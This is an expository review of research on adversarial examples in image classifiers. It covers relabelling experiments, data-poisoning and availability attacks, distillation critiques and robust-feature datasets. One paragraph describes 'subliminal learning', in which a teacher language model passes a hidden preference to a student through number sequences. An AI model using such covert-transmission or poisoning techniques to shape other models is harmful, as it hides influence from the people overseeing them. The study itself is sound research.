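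The network trained under natural labels fitted 99.99% of the perturbed training images, so its low accuracy isn't a failure to learn. When Fowl and colleagues showed it the original versions of those images, it got 6.16% of them right. Slight degradation of the images doesn't explain the low accuracy either, since random noise with the same limit on each pixel lowered accuracy by only four points. The damage came from something specific to the adversarial perturbations, and it grew with the number of attack steps. Natural-label accuracy was 76.4% after a single-step attack, 16.5% after 50 PGD steps, 9.9% after 100 and 6.3% after 250.

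This matches the linear example, in which the learner mistook the planted signal for a property of the wrong class. If the same thing happens here, a network trained on airplanes altered towards "cat" but labelled "airplane" should classify natural photographs of cats as airplanes. Fowl and colleagues tested this with the class-targeted set and found that, on clean test images, the new network confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had linked. We would not expect the errors to match these pairs if the perturbations had merely pushed the images into a region where networks behave unpredictably.

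### When natural labels do less damage

Natural labels cause this damage only when the perturbation predicts the natural label. In the linear example, if the attacker picks targets at random and the training set keeps the natural labels, the perturbations average out and training produces exactly the standard model.

Something similar may explain the results of Fowl and colleagues on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. A clean ResNet-18 scored 66.6%. At 8/255, the untargeted attack reduced this to 36.6% and the class-targeted attack to 1.5%. Even at 4/255, the class-targeted attack reduced it to 3.6%. The researchers observed that untargeted attacks push images into a fairly small number of classes. They suggest that a perturbation shared by many classes doesn't help the network tell them apart, so the network tends not to use it. A class-targeted attack gives each class its own characteristic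 perturbation, which does help the network distinguish the classes.

The result also depends on which network is attacked. When Fowl and colleagues crafted the perturbations against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a new ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images with natural labels still reached 81.8% accuracy. This agrees with the 65.5% that Ilyas and colleagues found for shifted labels in the same situation. In both cases the attack added little fragile information, and the natural label was again the useful one.

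Clean data also removes most of the harm. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images left unmodified, training on the mixed set gave 85.3% accuracy, a little better than the 82.3% from the clean tenth alone. With half the images clean, the poisoned half made almost no difference (92.2% against 92.5%). Clean images of cats labelled "cat" contradict the false association, and the network seems to be influenced more by them. In a face recognition test, perturbing all the training photographs of only 50 people in a large dataset cut accuracy on those people from 86% to 8%, even though the images of more than 10,000 other people were clean. So clean data probably helps only if it includes examples of the same class.

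The length of training also matters. In *Poisons That Are Learned Faster Are More Effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) found that a leading error-maximizing poison, a type that includes untargeted adversarial examples, was seven times less effective when training on the poisoned data stopped at epoch 8 (after eight passes through the data). They argue that researchers should judge poisons by the highest test accuracy reached during training, not the final value. A network may well learn some visible features early and lose the benefit later as it fits the perturbations more closely. The 6.3% figure therefore describes a network trained to the end, and stopping earlier might have given a considerably better result.

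### Checking what the adversarial labels taught

Fowl and colleagues obtained 79.0% under adversarial labels, which is higher than either CIFAR-10 result from Ilyas and colleagues, but the attacks were very different. If every pixel value moved by the full 8/255 that Fowl and colleagues allowed, the $\ell_2$ distance would be about 1.7, more than three times the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. The attack by Fowl and colleagues was also untargeted, so the adversarial label was whatever wrong class the attacked network predicted. Images of dogs could therefore get several different labels, which made the visible dog a less reliable guide to the label than it is under a fixed rule.

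The new network might also reach high accuracy without useful features in the images, by copying the class boundaries of the network that supplied the adversarial labels. That network had already learned CIFAR-10 properly, and any large collection of its predictions contains some information about its boundaries. To see how much this could contribute, Fowl and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 network to label the images in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A new ResNet-18 trained on the house numbers with these labels scored 30.2% on real CIFAR-10 test images. The highest score among the five architectures was 40.7%.

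The researchers take the gap between 30% and 79% as confirmation that the perturbed images contain useful features. The gap supports that view, but a network trained only on house numbers with CIFAR-10 labels should score 10% if the labels carry no information, and it scored 30%. Copying must therefore explain some of what a network can learn this way. Subtracting 30 from 79 doesn't give the rest, because perturbed CIFAR-10 images may be much better than house numbers for copying boundaries between animals.

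A second experiment makes it less likely that copying is the full explanation. Fowl and colleagues removed every photograph of a cat from the class-targeted set with adversarial labels. Under their rule, the images labelled "cat" were all altered photographs of airplanes, yet the new network could still recognise natural photographs of cats. The attack had evidently added something to the airplanes that was similar enough to something in real cats for the network to recognise them.

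The same network failed on frogs. The photographs labelled "frog" were all altered cats, so removing the cats also removed the label "frog" from the training set. The set still contained photographs of frogs, altered towards "truck" and labelled "truck". The network therefore learned to associate visible frogs with "truck" and tended to give that answer for natural frogs, as the visible rule predicts. In the full training set, the fragile frog features had their own label and mostly outweighed the visible features, but without that label the visible features determined the answer. Networks trained on these sets seem to learn both signals, and which one prevails depends on what else is in the data.

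### The sense in which the content is "semantic"

Fowl and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples contain "useful semantic content, just with the 'wrong' labels", and they add that the labels are wrong according to a network but not to a human. The training results support the network's labels in one limited respect. When the set of perturbed images is fixed, another network trained on them learns to classify natural photographs much better from the first network's labels than from the human ones.

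This is evidence of predictive content in the sense used here. The content is not specific to the attacked network, because networks with different architectures and random initialisations learn it too. Older accounts of adversarial examples would not lead one to expect this. If the attack only exploited an accidental pocket or a badly tilted decision boundary, training on the resulting examples should not teach a network to recognise cats.

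None of these experiments is evidence that the perturbations contain visible content, since nobody in them looked at the perturbations and tried to name the target class. Relabelling tests also can't distinguish parts of the animal from artefacts of the dataset. "Semantic" is a strong word for a signal that could be either, and "predictive of the class" would cover everything that Fowl and colleagues measured.

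The adversarial label, "cat", does well in this comparison because the test uses unmodified photographs and the perturbations never change during training. The comparison doesn't show that "cat" is the better label for a perturbed airplane in general, since "cat" is wrong by definition if the aim is to classify perturbed airplanes as people do.

### How robust the resulting networks are

A network that has learned mainly from fragile features should be easy to attack, and in the linear example the two adversarial-label models had robust accuracies of 6% and 3%. Only the medical study measured this for networks trained on relabelled images. Their accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 was at most 0.04%. Networks trained in the standard way on the original images did equally badly, while adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%. Training on the relabelled set therefore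 reproduced part of the original network's accuracy and almost all of its vulnerability.

There is less evidence about robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues and Crawford and colleagues reported it for datasets that they rebuilt from a network's internal features, but not for the random-target and fixed-rule sets. Fowl and colleagues reported only clean accuracy. For the natural-label networks, though, clean accuracy is enough to show that robust accuracy is low. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the network that scored 6.3% on clean test images has a robust accuracy of at most 6.3%.

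The network classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images correctly but only 6.16% of the original photographs, although each original lies within 8/255 of its perturbed version. An attacker could therefore make the network misclassify nearly all of its own training data by undoing the perturbation. Training on adversarial examples with correct labels did not make the network robust, because it only had to fit one fixed point near each photograph and could do so using the features that the attack had altered.

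When Fowl and colleagues applied adversarial training to the class-targeted poisoned set, still with natural labels, clean accuracy rose to 83.0%. Adding random noise during training gave only 6.6%, and the best of the other defences they tried, which clips the training gradients and adds noise to them, reached 24.6%. Adversarial training requires the network to predict the same class everywhere within the perturbation budget around each training image, including at the original photograph. A network that meets this requirement can't rely on the planted features.

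## Other explanations and the experiments that test them

The relabelling experiments rest on an argument by elimination. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still learns to classify natural photographs, so the perturbations must have supplied the information about the classes. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the same six researchers who ran the original experiments, describes the alternative they wanted to exclude. Suppose a classifier puts a large weight on a feature that is unrelated to cats or dogs in new photographs. An attacker could fool the classifier by changing this feature, but a new network trained on the altered images would learn to rely on it too and do badly on natural test images.

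This kind of argument is weaker if it overlooks an alternative explanation. In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several comments that added alternatives, along with replies from Engstrom and colleagues. Research on data poisoning has since added another.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left out the perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to relabel all 50,000 training images. He then deleted every image that the network had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unmodified photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these photographs reached 49.7% on the CIFAR-10 test set, higher than the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues got from the fixed rule.

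Wallace regards both results as forms of distillation, in which a new model learns by copying an old model's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this might work. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse in a field "frog". A new network that learns the same association from the mislabeled horse will then classify some real frogs correctly.

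Two further experiments tested extreme versions of the idea. In the first, Wallace scattered 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label and fitted a small network to them. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate to change the network's answers, and trained a second network on the moved points with the changed labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Guessing would get 16 right on average, and 23 or more only about once in a hundred tries. The original labels were random, so there were no real classes to learn, and the second network could only have picked up the first one's boundaries.

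In the other experiment, he trained a network on handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified 91.0% of real handwritten digits correctly. The copying worked far better than in the house-number control of Fowl and colleagues, where the new ResNet-18 scored 30.2%, but telling digits apart is also much easier than classifying CIFAR-10 images.

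Engstrom and colleagues reply that their new networks often had a different architecture from the attacked one, so the new networks could not have copied its weights. They could only have copied its features, as the original paper had proposed. If those features were useless for classifying natural images, a network that copied them would have classified those images poorly. Engstrom and colleagues also question how much matching labels can determine. About $d+1$ labelled points are enough to recover a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, but a deep network can fit far more points than its training set contains.

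Both sides accept that information passes from the old network to the new one, so the important question is where it enters the training set. In Wallace's main experiment, the old network chooses the labels, so each label reflects something in the unmodified photograph. Ilyas and colleagues chose the label before the attack, by a random draw or a fixed rule. A randomly drawn label contains no information about the network, so anything useful that the new network learned must have come through the changed pixels. Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but not that the perturbations did nothing in the original experiments.

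The objection has more force against the accuracy that Fowl and colleagues obtained under adversarial labels, because their attack was untargeted and each label was whichever wrong class the attacked network ended up predicting. A photograph of a dog that already looked a little like a cat would often have been pushed towards "cat", and that label would have partly fitted the unmodified photograph too.

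Even when the information comes through the pixels, it might be about the patterns one network uses to classify images rather than about cats. The two are hard to separate in a network with 95% accuracy, since most of the patterns it uses also work on real cats. Separating them requires perturbations that exploit only the patterns that fail on real cats.

### A comparison with subliminal learning

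Language models show an effect that looks similar, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 as "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. After training, the student answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. As with the relabelled images, a person can see no connection between the training data and what the student learns.

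Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. Most of their experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, with a size set by its rank. In one series, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. When the student had a standard opening instruction during training but not during testing, it mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers at any rank.

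The image experiments are much less sensitive to the training setup. Ilyas and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues trained all the weights of their new networks from fresh random values, and the effect carried over to other architectures. Wallace's copying experiments also used freshly initialized networks. So neither relabelling nor distillation needs a shared starting model to work on images. Nief and colleagues focused on the size of the LoRA addition and the prompt, so it remains open how much subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

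A more basic difference is that the student language model already has a great deal of information about cats, and training on the numbers only has to shift a preference. A new image network starts with no information about cats and has to learn what distinguishes them from nine other classes. Subliminal learning shows that data can transmit something by a route peculiar to the models involved, but it is weak evidence that relabelling works in the same way.

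### Robust features in the random-target set

Another objection is that the perturbations do contain class information, but that this information may not be fragile. When the targets are random, the visible content of an image is unrelated to its label before the attack. But the attack may push every feature slightly towards the target, including the robust ones. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by up to 0.1. Random labelling makes the feature's correlation with the label zero. Moving the feature 0.1 towards the target makes the correlation slightly positive, which may be enough for a learner to find the right direction.

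Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a learner could gain from such leakage.

1. He took a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It has one list of weights $w_i$ for each class, which gives ten features of the form $f_i(x) = w_i\cdot x$.
2. He checked that these features are robust within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.25. For a linear feature this needs no attack, because a perturbation of that length can change $f_i$ by at most $0.25\,\|w_i\|_2$. He used two criteria: each feature had to stay useful for at least one class under the worst perturbation, or the classifier's predictions had to stay fixed for at least 80% of test images. The ten features met both.
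3. He reduced every image in the relabelled set to these ten numbers, trained a new linear classifier on them with the adversarial labels, and tested it on natural images.

The new classifier had access only to the ten robust features, so any accuracy above chance had to come from them. It scored 23.5% with random targets, compared with 10% for guessing.

Goh describes this as at least 23.5 points out of 88. However, 88% is the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet. Goh's features and test images come from CIFAR-10, for which the figure is 63.3%. Guessing also accounts for 10 of the 23.5 points. Goh's own reason for calling the bound weak is that robust features taken from a deep network might reach a higher accuracy than ten linear ones.

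The bound shows that robust features are enough for a learner to reach 23.5% accuracy. It doesn't show that they explain at least 23.5 points of the original ResNet-50's accuracy, and nobody has measured how much that network relied on them. A network may rely little on features that would give high accuracy on their own, as in the linear example with one strong feature and 1,000 weak ones. A learner given only the strong feature from the random-target set would classify 84% of natural inputs correctly, but when a learner has all the features, removing the strong one lowers its accuracy only from 95% to 94%.

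Under the fixed rule, the same ten features gave 6.81% accuracy, which is below chance. We would expect this if the robust features still point to the original class while the label is a different class. In the linear example, the strong feature alone would give 16% in a two-class problem. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy under the fixed rule, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule set partly because of this problem. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for fragile features than the higher 63.3% result.

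### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain as little class information as possible. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an airplane will probably make the photograph slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, he trained ten more ResNet-18s that differed from the attacked network $f$ only in their random starting weights, and used PGD to minimize

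$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards "airplane", and the second keeps the other ten networks at "dog". If making the image bluer would push all eleven networks towards "airplane", the second term discourages that change. Most of the remaining change affects only $f$.

He tested these examples on a newly trained network that was not among the ten. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them and scored the resulting network against both the true classes and the shifted classes that the visible rule gives. The budget was 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2.5 for $\ell_2$ attacks, five times the $\ell_2$ budget of Ilyas and colleagues.

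| Attack | Fools attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after retraining, true class | Accuracy after retraining, shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

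The new examples fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, and a network trained on them learned the visible rule. Crawford and colleagues used the same kind of loss to build the examples behind their near-chance scores of 7.8% under the fixed rule and 11.3% with random targets.

This also tests the distillation explanation. The attacked network gives nearly all of these images their adversarial labels, just as it does with ordinary adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues point out that if training on enough labels that match the attacked network's outputs could reproduce that network, the new network should have learned from these images too.

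Under the fixed rule, the new network may have learned an easy visible rule instead. The second term of the loss may even have made that rule easier to learn, by strengthening whatever the ten other networks use to recognise a dog. The random-target version that Crawford and colleagues ran avoids both problems, because no visible rule predicts the label. Accuracy was still near chance, which makes this version the more convincing evidence against simple copying. Wallace showed that some copying does happen, but it seems to need examples that reflect the parts of the old network that work on natural images.

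The rows for ordinary PGD also weaken one of the replies. Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD added only a little class information, networks trained under the fixed rule would mostly follow the visible content, whereas theirs followed the perturbations. With the $\ell_\infty$ attack in Nakkiran's replication, the network followed the visible rule 40.4% of the time and predicted the true class, as the perturbations would lead it to, only 23.7% of the time. It still learned something from the perturbations, because if its other predictions had been random guesses among the remaining nine classes, it would have picked the true class only about 7% of the time. But whether a network relies more on the perturbations than on the visible content evidently depends on the attack and the training recipe.

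Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable on data that has no fragile features under any reasonable definition. His images were all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule classifies such images robustly even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changing the pixels by only 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network. The vulnerability seems to appear when the network bends its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

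Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs will not remove all adversarial examples. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They added that the non-transferring examples fit their earlier finding that architectures that learn more from a relabelled set also tend to be easier to fool by transfer. This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, though the words "are not bugs" in the original paper's title suggest the stronger claim.

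### Measuring how many adversarial examples are bugs

If both kinds exist, it matters which kind an ordinary attack tends to find. Crawford and colleagues measured this with four more networks, trained in the same way as the attacked one but from different random seeds. Let $\tilde f(x)$ be the average of their predicted probabilities. For an original image $x$ of class $y$ and an adversarial version $x'$ that the attacked network assigns to class $y'$, the measure is

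$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\ \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,y'}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The denominator is the average distance between the four networks' outputs for natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would. If the value is near 0, their outputs hardly change, and Crawford and colleagues count the example as an adversarial bug.

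One experiment checked the idea behind the measure by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. A network trained with such changes should respond to a real feature in much the same way before and after them. Ordinary PGD examples kept their adversarial label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for examples built by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which went back to the natural label.

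The next table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with $JS_\Delta$ below 0.1, for two ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 100 steps of targeted PGD. The second network was trained with sharpness-aware minimization.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
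| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With standard training, most successful examples at the smallest budget were bugs, and almost none were at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than shared features do, and that gradient-based attacks tend to change shared features once the budget is large enough. The pattern was similar on house numbers. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the share of bugs fell more slowly, from 42.8% at 5/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

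The percentages cover only successful attacks, and most attacks at 1/255 fail. As a share of all test images, bugs rise from roughly a fifth at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, then decline.

By this measure, bugs are rare at 8/255, the budget Fowl and colleagues used for most of their tests. Crawford and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.38 to change shared features in a standard network, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Ilyas and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, which was probably too small for some images, so their original relabelled sets may have contained a fair number of bugs alongside the useful examples.

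One weakness of the measure is that the four networks share the attacked network's architecture and training recipe. A quirk common to all networks of that kind would count as a feature of the data, even if it was useless for classifying natural images. The measure can detect that something is shared, but only a retraining experiment can show that it is useful. Crawford and colleagues also say that bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuum, so the cut-off at 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary.

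### Removing bugs without changing the features

If bugs and fragile features are separate weaknesses, some training method might fix one and leave the other alone. Sharpness-aware minimization appears to do this. It looks for weights $w$ at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v, x, y)\Big]$$

The formula looks like adversarial training, except that the worst-case perturbation $v$ applies to the weights instead of the image. Networks trained this way resist small attacks somewhat better than standard ones, and earlier researchers had suggested that these networks learn more robust features.

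Crawford and colleagues had a reason to expect a different effect. They plotted the loss for the adversarial label while moving adversarial images in random directions. Around a bug, the loss has a sharp minimum, so even a small random change moves the image out of it. Around a feature-based example, the loss is about as flat as around a natural image. A method that penalizes sharpness might therefore remove bugs in particular.

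The table above supports this. At 3/255, sharpness-aware minimization cut the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%, and on house numbers from 34.7% to 0.2%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, but at 5/255 it was 0.7% with or without the method. The average $\ell_2$ distance needed to change shared features was 0.38 for both networks, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. The method made bugs harder to find but left the features as fragile as before, which is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. This also agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' claim that fixing bugs is not enough.

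### Shortcuts and the damage under natural labels

The objections so far concern training under adversarial labels. Nakkiran pointed out in 2019 that the relabelling result implies damage under natural labels too, by the renaming argument for ten classes. But that damage may have a simpler explanation. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a poison can work without any information about a wrong class, as long as the network can predict the label more easily from the poison than from the picture.

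They took the perturbations from several kinds of poison, labelled each with the natural class of its image, and trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, such a classifier fits only 49.9% of the training set. It fitted 91.5% of the perturbations from the untargeted attack of Fowl and colleagues, and 100% of those from their targeted attack and from three other poisons. The perturbations are therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of pixel values divide the classes nearly perfectly.

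Yu and colleagues tested whether this property is enough to cause the damage by making perturbations without photographs. They chose one corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, drew random points around it and turned each point into a faint pattern of square blocks. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with these patterns added scored 13.5% on clean test images, down from 94.7% without them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. The patterns were unrelated to any animal or vehicle, yet did almost as much harm as adversarial examples. A later method, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), builds on this finding and uses only linear classifiers to design poisons.

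So poor accuracy under natural labels is not by itself evidence that the perturbations contain information about another class. But an arbitrary pattern doesn't explain the other results. Clean photographs don't contain the pattern, so a network that relied only on it would have to guess and should score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Under a fixed rule for choosing the target class, changing from natural to adversarial labels would only rename the network's guesses and leave accuracy near 10%. Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7% with adversarial labels. Arbitrary patterns also don't explain why a network trained on airplanes altered towards "cat" calls real cats airplanes, as Fowl and colleagues observed.

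A perturbation can also be both separable and meaningful. In the linear example, every perturbation towards "cat" is identical, so the classes are trivial to separate, and that perturbation also points in a direction that helps recognise natural cats.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that a poison can work without being linearly separable. One synthetic poison, which adds patterns from an autoregressive process (where each pixel value depends on its neighbours), reduced clean accuracy to 13.8%. A linear classifier could fit only 39.6% of its perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean images. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate these perturbations, so a poison's perturbations may still need to be simple.

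They also tried to undo the poisons by training a linear classifier on the poisoned images and removing from every image the ten directions it had learned. This raised clean accuracy from 25.8% to 88.0% for the synthetic patterns of Yu and colleagues, but only from 8.0% to 14.7% for adversarial examples. The two poisons clearly differ in structure, but this isn't evidence of class content in the adversarial one, since the method also failed on the autoregressive patterns.

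A third test is more informative. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took a network trained on adversarial examples with natural labels, froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy rose to 70.0%, compared with 36.0% when they did the same to an untrained network. This suggests that the first network had learned real features and connected them to the wrong classes, but it doesn't show that those features came from the adversarial perturbations. A network trained on images with one fixed pattern of random noise added to each class recovered to 66.8%. Random noise contains no class features, so that network must have learned its useful features from the photographs themselves.

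With random noise, the useful features appeared in the first few epochs and then deteriorated as the network came to depend on the noise, but with adversarial examples they kept improving until the end of training, even while accuracy on clean images stayed below chance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial perturbations correspond to features that networks really use for classification. This difference in timing supports their explanation better than the 70% figure does.

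### Which results survive the controls

The controls weaken some of the original evidence much more than the rest. Low accuracy under natural labels is now weak evidence unless the pattern of errors accompanies it. Copying probably explains part of the high accuracy that Fowl and colleagues obtained under adversarial labels, since the attacked network chose the labels. The random-target results still show that an attack can put class information into the pixels, but some of that information may be robust.

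The fixed-rule result holds up best. A rule chooses the labels, so they contain no information from the attacked network. The robust features point to the wrong class, and an arbitrary pattern would not help classify natural photographs. Accuracy also falls below chance when the perturbations affect only the attacked network. The size of the effect is less certain, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD ranged from 23.7% in Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ replication to 43.7% in the original. The conclusion also applies only to attacks like PGD with a large enough budget, since at a budget of 1/255 most of the successful examples that Crawford and colleagues found against a standard network were bugs.

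## Whether the features help other kinds of learner

In all the relabelling experiments, the attacked network and the new network were both supervised classifiers, which learn from images with class labels. A feature might help every supervised classifier and still be useless to a network that learns from images in another way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that fragile features are like this and therefore should not be called real. They test the idea on another kind of dataset that Ilyas and colleagues invented, made by rebuilding each image from a network's internal features.

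### Rebuilding images from a network's features

A network such as a ResNet-50 turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers at its last hidden layer, $g(x)$, and computes its class scores as weighted sums of those numbers. Ilyas and colleagues treat the numbers as the features that the network uses. To rebuild a photograph of a dog, they start from a different training image picked at random, perhaps a ship, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to solve

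$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the network represents the altered ship $x_r$ nearly the same way it represents the dog $x$. The altered ship then goes into the new dataset with the label "dog". There is no perturbation budget, so the ship may change completely as long as the pixel values stay valid.

The aim is a distribution $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ in which the features used by the network, $F_C$, are as useful as before and all others are useless:

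$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}[y\cdot f(x)] = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[y\cdot f(x)] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Starting from a random image helps satisfy the second line, because the ship has no connection with the label "dog". But the method also assumes that the optimization does not change features outside $F_C$, and Ilyas and colleagues could not enforce this.

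An adversarially trained network produces a *robust* set, in which the rebuilt image looks like the dog. A network with standard training produces a *non-robust* set, in which the rebuilt image still looks mostly like the ship, because small pixel changes can shift that network's features enough. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

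| Training method and images | Clean | Robust, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robust rebuilt set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust rebuilt set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust set gained some robustness even though its training included no attacks. The one trained on the non-robust set had slightly higher clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images don't just encode the weights of the network that produced them.

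Training on the robust set still gave much less robustness than adversarial training. Part of the gap seems to come from the difference between rebuilt and natural images. Against attacks with a budget of 0.25, the network kept 77.3% accuracy on its training images, 62.5% on new images rebuilt in the same way and 48.3% on natural test images.

### How much of the robustness is real

Ilyas and colleagues attacked this network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with another attack loss, and its accuracy at a budget of 0.25 never dropped by more than two points. But both attacks follow the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels. If the gradient is close to zero around an image, these attacks have no direction to follow, even if adversarial examples exist nearby.

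Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found this problem with their own datasets. They optimized the training images directly, so that a model fitted to them would resist attacks. To make this feasible, they used kernel regression, which can describe infinitely wide networks and gives the trained model's output as an explicit formula in the training images. On handwritten digits, 5,000 optimized images gave 96.3% clean accuracy and 76.6% accuracy under PGD, with pixel changes of up to 0.3. But the models did poorly against attacks that don't rely on the gradient, and so did networks trained on the robust set of Ilyas and colleagues once the perturbation was large enough.

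Li and colleagues point out that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues found that a network trained on the robust set kept 8.2% accuracy without augmentation and 19.5% with random flips and crops. The second figure is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with weaker attacks, so most of the robustness Ilyas and colleagues reported at this budget was probably real, though small. The conference version of the paper by Li and colleagues nevertheless called these features non-robust even for supervised classifiers. A later version narrows the main conclusion to how the features behave across learning methods.

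Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets and 100 steps of targeted PGD.

| Training method and images | Clean | Robust, 3/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, robust rebuilt set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard, non-robust rebuilt set | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

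The robust set helps against small attacks, but at 8/255 the benefit is almost gone. Even these figures may overstate robustness, because targeted attacks fail more often than untargeted ones. The pattern was similar on house numbers. At 8/255, standard training on the robust set gave 12.7% robust accuracy, compared with 4.0% for standard training on the original images and 63.2% for adversarial training.

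### Why fragile features come back

Adversarial bugs, the quirks of individual networks, do not appear to be the main reason for the gap. If the robust set removed fragile features but gave no protection against bugs, most successful attacks should be bugs. Crawford and colleagues checked this with their measure of how far an adversarial example moves the outputs of other networks trained in the same way. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful examples against the network trained on the robust set counted as bugs. The attacker was mostly changing features that other networks trained on the same set had also learned.

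They then applied the rebuilding procedure again with the features of the network that had learned from the robust set. If those features were still robust, the new images should have looked like their target classes. Instead, they looked much more like the random images they started from, as in a non-robust set. This judgement by eye agrees with the attack results, though training another network on the new images would have been a stronger test. The network seems to have learned fragile features from a dataset designed to exclude them.

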